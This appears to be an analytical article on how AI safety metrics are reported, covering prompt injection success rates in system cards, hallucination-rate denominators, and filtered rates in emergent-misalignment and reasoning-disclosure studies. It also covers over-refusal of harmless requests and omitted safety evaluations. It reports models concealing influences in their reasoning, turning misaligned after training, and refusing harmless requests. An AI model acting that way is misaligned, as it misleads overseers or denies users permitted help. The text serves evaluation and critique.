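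A single-attempt success rate is sometimes the right one to report. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for a user, such as an email. If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 people and the attack works 2% of the time, about 20 of them will be affected. The rate after many attempts matters more when an attacker has one target and can keep trying.

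### Repeated attempts in recent system cards

Some developers now report success rates for both single and repeated attempts, including figures that make their models look bad. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that when the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, prompt injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts, so in a few scenarios almost every attempt evidently failed. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a coding test, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

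Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the share of successful attempts alongside the number of scenarios with at least one success. Gray Swan supplied the automated attacker, which had 200 attempts at each scenario. These are the results for two models without the safeguards designed specifically to detect prompt injection:

| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
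|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, original attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, original attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

In the computer-use test, Fable 5.1 looks safer if you count successful attempts, while Opus 5 looks safer if you count scenarios with at least one success. Attacks succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, out of 2,800 attempts each, and Anthropic treats the difference as noise. But all five successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 38,000 if successes were equally likely in every scenario.

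In the coding test, the order of the models depends on the attacker. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 against the original attacker, but much better against a version that Gray Swan had trained for longer on more varied attacks. With the stronger attacker, the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack is close to the maximum for both models, so only the share of successful attempts clearly separates them. Anthropic considers these conditions harsher than real ones, because the attacker trained on the test scenarios and a real attacker who made 200 attempts would risk detection.

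The coding results also describe more than one model. When Anthropic's filters detect a possible cyberattack, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. Against the original attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1 and accounted for all the successful attacks. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That zero is a conditional metric, because the filters decided which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have let through the ones that were easier to resist. The 9.26% success rate is a fair estimate for the product under this attack but is very little evidence about the new model.

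For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports refusal rates with confidence intervals on a fixed jailbreak test. On a second test, in which the attacker adapts over a conversation, it plots how often the model resists all n attempts as n increases. For prompt injection, it reports an average per query: Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Even at that rate, an attacker making 1,000 queries would have about an 88% chance of at least one success if failures were independent and equally likely.

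Both companies also used a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan and reported the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. It was 1.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for OpenAI's Astra. This is one of the closer comparisons available between developers, because the number of attempts is the same and the sets of attacks are nearly the same size, at 1,804 and 1,810. But OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic kept its general filters but left out its protections against prompt injection, and an older model answered in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. Those protections would probably have lowered Fable 5.1's rate further, so leaving them out is unlikely to explain its lead.

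Shorter summaries often give only one rate. Gray Swan leads its public tracker with the chance of success in a single attempt and labels it as such. In an announcement about Astra's safeguards, OpenAI says that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give the number of attempts alongside those figures. If the 91.5% comes from single attempts, an attacker with five attempts per request could succeed on between 8.5% and about 36% of requests. The low end assumes that the same requests get through every time, and the high end assumes that each attempt on any request has an independent 8.5% chance of success.

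## Safety and honesty rates whose denominator depends on the model

An attack success rate usually divides by a fixed number of attempts or requests. Other safety and honesty measures divide by a number that depends on the model's behaviour, such as how many questions it attempted. For example, if two models face the same 100 factual questions and may decline any of them, a rate based on attempted questions can have a different denominator for each model.

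| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong | 9 | 20 |
| Declined | 1 | 50 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 9% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 9% | 40% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 29% |

X looks more honest on the first two rates. Y looks more honest on the third because X answers so many questions correctly that few are left in that rate's denominator, and X guesses at nearly all of those. Averaging tokens only over correct answers has a similar problem.

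### Competing definitions of a hallucination rate

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Benchmarks use the name "hallucination rate" for different fractions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator in one of its rates. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a healthcare benchmark, divides by the number of incorrect responses, including refusals. The same model could score about 9% under the first definition and 90% under the second.

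*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. It reports "correct given attempted", the share of attempted questions that a model answers correctly. Alone, this measure would be easy to exploit, since a model that answered one question correctly and declined the rest would score 100%. Wei and colleagues want a model to answer as many questions correctly as it can without attempting those it is unsure of, so they also report the share of all questions answered correctly. *OpenHuEval* (2025), a benchmark about Hungary, also uses "correct given attempted".

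Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the third denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 questions, in which the prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This rate is meant to show users how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. That is worth measuring, and X does badly on it. But users rarely know in advance which questions a model can't answer, and across all questions X gives wrong answers less than half as often as Y. The two models' rates also cover different questions. X's rate covers only the ten questions it missed, which are probably harder on average than the 70 Y missed, because X answered at least 60 of those correctly.

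SimpleQA's published results contain a real reversal. The last two columns follow from the first three.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 79% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 98% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 53% | 84% |

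Claude 3 Haiku gave about a third as many wrong answers as GPT-4o, but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong.

Declining can also replace wrong answers with almost no loss of right ones. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini declined 28.5% of the questions, and GPT-4o mini declined 0.9%. They answered nearly the same share correctly (8.1% and 8.6%), but o1-mini got 63.4% wrong and GPT-4o mini got 90.5% wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise what it doesn't know.

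*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the Artificial Analysis test, ranks a different model first on each measure: Claude Fable 5.1 for accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon for hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon for net score (54), which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable's net score is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or 69% of those it didn't get right (its hallucination rate). Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so Fable gave over four times as many wrong answers.

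On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It is unlikely to know much about specialist law or medicine, so it probably achieved that rate by declining nearly every question.

The rate can also exaggerate a difference between models. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, and concludes that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more". Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57% at its highest reasoning setting. If the 86% comes from a similar setting, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. GLM-5.2 answered at most 28% wrongly, and would have answered about 20% wrongly if it got 30% of the questions right. On that assumption about the setting, GPT-5.5 gave more wrong answers than GLM-5.2, but it would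 have given three times as many only if the two models were equally accurate.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A single score can combine right and wrong answers, but it has to put a price on each. Wei and colleagues calculate an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted ones. It simplifies to

F = 2 × right / (all questions + attempted questions)

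Attempting one more question raises a model's F-score, on average, whenever its chance of being right exceeds half its current F-score. Y has an F-score of 40%, so it would raise its score on average by guessing at any question it has more than a 20% chance of getting right, even though most of these guesses could be wrong. Wei and colleagues recognise that the F-score can encourage guessing.

They suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −w for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering is worth q − w(1 − q) points on average, which is positive when

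q > w / (1 + w)

With w = 1, a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with w = 9, if it is more than 90% sure. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses w = 1, which gives X a score of 81 and Y a score of 10. With w = 9, X would score 9 and Y would score −150.

A model that declines every question scores zero for any w. When Jackson and colleagues published their results, that score would have ranked fourth of 36 models. They consider this a limitation and suggest a smaller penalty, though none of the models they tested attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. The company's broader Intelligence Index also includes the hallucination rate. According to Raschka, who writes about language models, Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the index and the "non-hallucination rate" another 5%. A model could earn full marks on that 5% by declining every question.

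The size of the penalty for wrong answers can decide whether a new model counts as an improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 does better on accuracy alone, but would do worse than Mythos 5 under a heavier penalty.

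Another solution is to discourage models from declining. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports results on a 1,000-question revision of the benchmark. When given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, so their accuracy scores partly measured willingness to guess. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes accuracy easier to compare, but the test no longer shows whether a model declines when it should.

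Safety refusals also complicate scores on capability tests. Claude Fable 5, like Fable 5.1, passes some sensitive requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The first set measures what a customer receives, and the second is closer to what Fable 5 itself delivers.

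### Coverage and the risk–coverage curve

Researchers studied when a classifier should decline long before language models existed. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow (1970), who worked out the best rule for trading errors against the cost of rejecting a case. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets out the two quantities that later work uses:

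coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Multiplying coverage by selective risk gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. Y has a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 40%, so it answers 20% of all questions incorrectly. X has a coverage of 99% and a selective risk of 9%, so it answers about 9% incorrectly.

If a system attaches a confidence score to each answer, an evaluator can set a threshold and withhold every answer below it. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and, if the scores are informative, also reduces risk. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four wrong. Ranked from most to least confident, the wrong answers are the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth.

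| Answers given | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 most confident | 40% | 0% |
| 7 most confident | 70% | 14% |
| All 10 | 100% | 40% |

The risk–coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage. A developer who reported only the first row could advertise the model as error-free. If the confidence scores carried no information, the curve would on average be flat at 40%.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage and the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. The area depends on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores, so a model that gets more questions right will usually have a lower curve even if its confidence scores are poor. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* cites Gu and Hopkins (2023), who propose separate metrics for the quality of the confidence scores.

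A model trained to decline by itself has no threshold to adjust, so it gives a single point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) handles this by adjusting the other method's threshold until both have the same coverage, then comparing their risks. For X and Y, an evaluator would keep X's 50 most confident answers. Even if all nine of X's errors were among them, its risk would be 18%, compared with 40% for Y. X therefore has lower risk than Y at the same coverage, however poor its confidence scores are, which the 90% and 29% hallucination rates did not show.

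### Measures that discard some cases first

Some measures of honesty and alignment discard cases that seem irrelevant before calculating a rate. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to questions and counted only the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. This is reasonable because a model that ignored a hint had no influence to disclose, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how often hints change the model's answers.

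Suppose models G and H each answer 1,000 questions that include hints. The hints change 40 of G's answers, and G's written reasoning omits the hint in 30 of those cases. The hints change 400 of H's answers, and H's reasoning omits the hint in 200 of those. H looks more honest because its omission rate is 50%, compared with 75% for G. But someone who reads the reasoning would miss the hint's influence on 20% of all H's answers and only 3% of all G's.

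The filter can also keep cases it should drop. If 10 of G's 40 changes would have happened on a second run without the hint, G had nothing to disclose in those 10, and its true rate of concealment could be 20 out of 30. A hint may also strengthen an answer the model would have given anyway, and a test based on changed answers cannot detect this. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other tests that alter the reasoning, for example by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it.

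In experiments on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They excluded incoherent answers when calculating the rate of misaligned answers, because training can damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense, which is poor evidence of harmful tendencies.

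*Conditional misalignment* (2026), a follow-up, uses such a filter with several criteria. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. The paper drops answers that score 50 or less for coherence, then counts the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment as misaligned. In some experiments it raises the coherence threshold to 99. It also drops refusals and, in some experiments, answers that are mainly code.

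Filtering out incoherent answers hides how often training made the model incoherent, and dropping refusals can raise the misalignment rate. If a model gives 20 misaligned answers, 40 acceptable ones and 40 refusals, its misalignment rate is 20% with refusals counted and 33% without them. If refusals are dropped, a model that gave acceptable answers in place of some refusals would appear better aligned, even with the same number of misaligned answers.

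### Limits on the unfiltered rate

As with missing benchmark tasks, a reader can put limits on what a filter hides if the paper gives the share of answers it kept. Let c be that share, m the share of bad answers among those kept, and d the unknown share of bad answers among those dropped. The rate over all answers is

mc + d(1 − c)

The rate among dropped answers, d, must lie between 0 and 1, so the rate over all answers lies between mc and mc + (1 − c), where c is the share of answers kept and m is the rate among them. The width of this range is 1 − c, the share of answers dropped, and a larger sample does not narrow it.

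| Model | Kept (c) | Bad among kept (m) | Bad among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Trained model J | 60% | 20% | 12% to 52% |
| Trained model K | 95% | 15% | 14% to 19% |

Both trained models are worse than the original whatever the dropped answers contained, so the filter could not have caused that result. But it could have caused the difference between J and K. Their ranges overlap, so J's rate over all answers could be lower than K's even though J's filtered rate is higher.

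Sometimes the reader knows what the filter dropped. A declined question cannot be a wrong answer, so d, the error rate among dropped questions, is zero, and the rate over all questions is exactly mc, the reported rate times the share of questions answered. Refusals in the misalignment experiments likewise cannot be harmful answers, but some of the dropped incoherent answers may contain harmful material.

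*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the share of coherent answers in some of its tables. One trained model gave misaligned answers 25.9% of the time over 700 responses, all of them coherent, so its rate over all answers is also 25.9%. Another table gives only the average coherence score. After training on insecure code, one model had a misalignment rate of 4.25% and an average coherence of 93.2. With that average, at most 13.5% of the answers could have scored 50 or less. If the 4.25% excludes those answers, the rate over all answers is between 3.7% and 17.2%. Reporting the coherent share would have removed most of this uncertainty.

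### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones, and changing the filter or denominator doesn't fix this. The evaluator also needs to measure the over-refusal rate, which is the fraction of requests the model refuses in a second set of harmless requests that may look risky.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 openly available models. These are five of their results on OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones:

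| Model | Refuses harmless requests | Complies unsafely with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The last column alone shows little difference between Qwen and Llama, although Llama refused about 14 times as many harmless requests. Airavata did worse than Qwen, Llama and Falcon on both measures, so a model that refuses often is not necessarily safe.

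Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability. With so few models, though, the 95% interval is about −0.46 to 0.40, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. The harmful compliance rates are also less certain than the over-refusal rates, because the two judge models agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance.

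An average over-refusal rate can hide differences between demographic groups. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about such groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Al Hasan and Biswas also adjust for the mix of prompts, since a group that appears more often in toxic prompts will have a higher raw refusal rate even if the model treats every group alike.

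The lack of correlation between models does not mean that a developer can reduce harmful compliance in a given model for free. *OPIUM* (2026) tests a "refusal vector", an adjustment to a model's internal activity that makes it refuse more often, and proposes a more selective version. The results for Qwen2.5-7B come from 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless ones:

| Version | Complies with harmful requests | Fully complies with harmless requests |
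|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Standard refusal vector | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% |

A paper could report only that the standard vector cut compliance with harmful requests by more than half. OPIUM keeps only about a quarter of that reduction but makes the model more helpful than it was originally. OPIUM's compliance rate on harmless requests also rises from 61.3% to 94.3% if safe partial answers count as compliance.

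Anthropic's system cards now report both undesirable responses to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, and these two error rates often move in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable responses to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic reports that on coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A model can also do well on both measures. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

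When the two rates conflict, which model is better depends on how common harmful requests are and how much worse it is to answer one than to refuse a harmless request. *Section 8*, hugobowne's notes on an Anthropic system card, gives figures for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.27% of harmful requests and refused 0.71% of harmless ones. Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of harmless ones. Most of its failures on harmful requests involved questions about illegal and controlled substances.

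Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests on sensitive topics, of which 1% are harmful, and both models perform as they did in the tests. Opus 4.6 would give about 7 harmful answers and refuse 703 harmless requests, while Mythos Preview would give about 22 and refuse 59. Opus 4.6 is the better choice only if one harmful answer is at least 45 times as bad as one needless refusal. If 10% of the requests were harmful, that threshold would fall to about 4 times.

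## Tests and failures left out of developers' safety reports

A misleading denominator at least belongs to a result that somebody published. A developer can also leave out a whole test, and a gap in a system card can come about in four ways:

- The developer never ran the test.
- It ran the test and kept the result private.
- It published the result well after releasing the model.
- It published the result without the detail that readers need to interpret it.

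Outsiders can spot a late result by comparing dates, and can usually spot missing detail by reading the report. But if no result is published, they can't tell whether anyone ran the test unless the developer, a tester or a journalist tells them.

### What a missing result suggests

Suppose developers run a safety test on 50 of 100 models, and 40 pass. They publish most of the passes and few of the failures.

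| | Published | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Never tested | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The failure rate is 5% among published results and 20% among all tested models. A reader can't conclude much from a missing result, because only 8 of the 62 models without a published result (13%) failed the test. If the reader knew which models the developers had tested, a missing result would be a bad sign, since 8 of the 12 tested models without a published result (67%) failed. A developer with a bad result therefore has a reason to be vague about which tests it ran.

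Outsiders can sometimes learn that a developer skipped a test by comparing its report with earlier ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticises Anthropic for not including a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help and others without it, in its latest round of risk assessment. Companies may also announce the change themselves. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it assesses before a release. In other cases the press finds out. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

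### Counts of published safety results

The largest count, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises an October Reuters story about the count.

| Releases | Number | Share |
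|---|---|---|
| With a safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With no safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could find | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases, which presumably had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

The companies could have tested models privately, so they could have tested anywhere from 3.6% to 100% of their releases. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has also run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

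The 3.6% figure also depends on the choice of denominator, which counts every release equally. The count averages 95 releases per company, so many are probably small variants or minor updates. A company that published a full report for its main model and nothing for nine smaller versions would score 10%, even if nearly all its users were on the main model. This is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 3.6%, but weighting releases by use could change the figure considerably.

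The 3.6% can't be compared directly with a figure for American and European developers, because the available comparisons measure other things. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards, with a total of about 476,000 words, for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. Some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a few. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was the first of xAI's Grok models with extensive documentation.

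The online version of the collection, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, now has 28 cards from nine developers. Sixteen are from OpenAI and Anthropic, and two are from Mistral, a European company. Because the collection includes only models that have cards, it can't show how many releases have none. A fair comparison with the Chinese figure would start from a list of every Western release, including the small ones, and look for a matching safety result for each.

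*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from a team led by Stanford researchers, scores companies instead of releases. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, but the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the questions and added companies between the two editions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The index also covers topics such as training data and computing power, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company hides safety results.

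The Future of Life Institute's safety index found major gaps in what xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies disclose about their risk assessments, and placed all five well behind the three leading companies. xAI and Meta are American, so nationality is only part of the explanation.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised its lead on common benchmarks, but published no model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) explain in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for major new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it also promised to be open about its risk assessments and the role of outside testers.

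On 2 April Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a six-page model card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and pointed out that it lacked important results, such as those from red teaming. He could not tell from the card whether Google had yet to finish its tests or had finished them and decided to hold the results until a full release.

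Google called the suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate", a defence that depended on what counts as a release. Google promises in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models become generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a "preview", although the public could already use it. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, adds that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage.

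Under that rule, a company can postpone a report by keeping the experimental label. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards, notes that the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro came out only as an experimental model. Google also changed labels in a later card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, renaming the March version "Experimental" and giving the name "Preview" to a version from May. Google explained the change in a footnote, but someone matching results to models by name could easily match the wrong ones.

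The longer report on Gemini 2.5 appeared in late June, about three months after the public could first use the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5.

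The reply supports Google's claim that it did safety testing but doesn't give the dates or results. Google's account of what it tested may be accurate, but people who used the model in April had to trust that account, even though the company had been able to publish the benchmark scores on time.

OpenAI, like Google, released products without a safety report at launch. It published the report for its Deep Research tool weeks later and published none for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI had more capable ones. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI had also promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so the safety results for GPT-4o could not establish whether the newer model was safe.

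### Results that don't support the safety conclusion

A safety report can be complete and on time and still not explain how its results support its conclusions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, made this argument in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic test whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, then conclude that the danger is acceptable. Stein-Perlman objects that the companies usually don't explain why their models' scores, which are often high, support that conclusion, or what scores would have changed it.

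To rule out a dangerous ability with a test, a developer must show that any model with the ability would score at least some threshold T, and that its own model scored below T. OpenAI reported o3's results on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called it nearly saturated, and it matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI gave no value for T, and if T is at or below expert level, o3 did not score below it.

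The four results are compatible with o3 being below OpenAI's danger threshold, but they do little to show it. A model could plausibly do well on all four tests without being dangerous, because answering written questions is much easier than guiding a novice through laboratory work. In that case, OpenAI's conclusion must depend on other evidence, such as how novices do with the model's help, and Stein-Perlman found no explanation of this in the report. OpenAI did warn, fairly candidly, that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

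He makes a similar complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said the model could not consistently help with the key stages of building a weapon, and it gave scores on six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. It also mentioned open-ended red teaming but did not give the results. This evidence may well support Google's conclusion, but readers can't check whether it does.

Stein-Perlman also argues that developers often fail to draw out a model's full ability, for example by withholding useful tools. The resulting lower scores would hurt the developer on an ordinary benchmark, but they make the model look safer on a test of dangerous abilities.

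| Test | Developer's score | Score with a different method |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |
| AI research tasks, Google DeepMind | about 0.15 | about 0.72 (several attempts allowed) |
| One set of cyberattack tests, Meta | 5% | 100% (outside researchers) |

In the first row, METR's method added 0.30 to the score, while Anthropic's next model scored only 0.03 higher in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had noted, without explaining why, that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. In the second row, Google DeepMind itself recalculated the score, and the new figure made its model look more capable of the potentially dangerous work it was testing for. Meta's conclusion that its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities turned out to be right, even though its tests were poor.

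These cases can't show how common the problem is. Stein-Perlman calls them cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. But other reviews find similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. These details can matter a great deal, since an evaluator who has a few days with a filtered model will probably find less than one who has a month with an unfiltered model.

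Longer reports still leave out details. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the system card for two of Anthropic's 2026 models in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, and that the card understated how serious some declines in safety were. It found comparable limitations in cards from OpenAI and Google, but judged that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than they did.

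### Safetywashing

A developer can also choose safety tests that any more capable model would pass more often, and then present a gain in general ability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this "safetywashing" in a paper of that name.

They first gave each model a capability score. This is a weighted sum of its standardised results on ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and mathematics, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

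ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, so the test adds little to the capability ranking. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, Σd² is 14 and ρ is 0.3.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with models' general capabilities, including scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Other benchmarks had low correlations, including some tests of social bias. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they had more of that knowledge.

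The way of scoring can produce the correlation by itself. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model L is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while model M is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

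- L scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- M scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

Lower Brier scores are better, so M's developer could announce that the score had fallen by more than 60%. The whole improvement comes from M answering more questions correctly.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models give fewer dangerous medical answers, their users are safer, whatever the cause. The correlation matters when a developer credits its safety work for the gain, or when a funder wants to know which research needs support. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also have one. The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include, so figures from 2024 may not hold for today's models.

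Later work tried to measure accuracy and honesty separately within a single test. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), from a team that overlaps with Ren and colleagues, first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. A test that scored only whether the final statements were true would not have separated these two results.

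For an existing benchmark, an evaluator can estimate how much of a gain is due to capability. Suppose a new model scores 86 on a safety test and its predecessor scored 75. If equally capable models typically score 85, only about one point of the 11-point gain exceeds what the new model's capability would predict.

### Unfavourable results that developers publish

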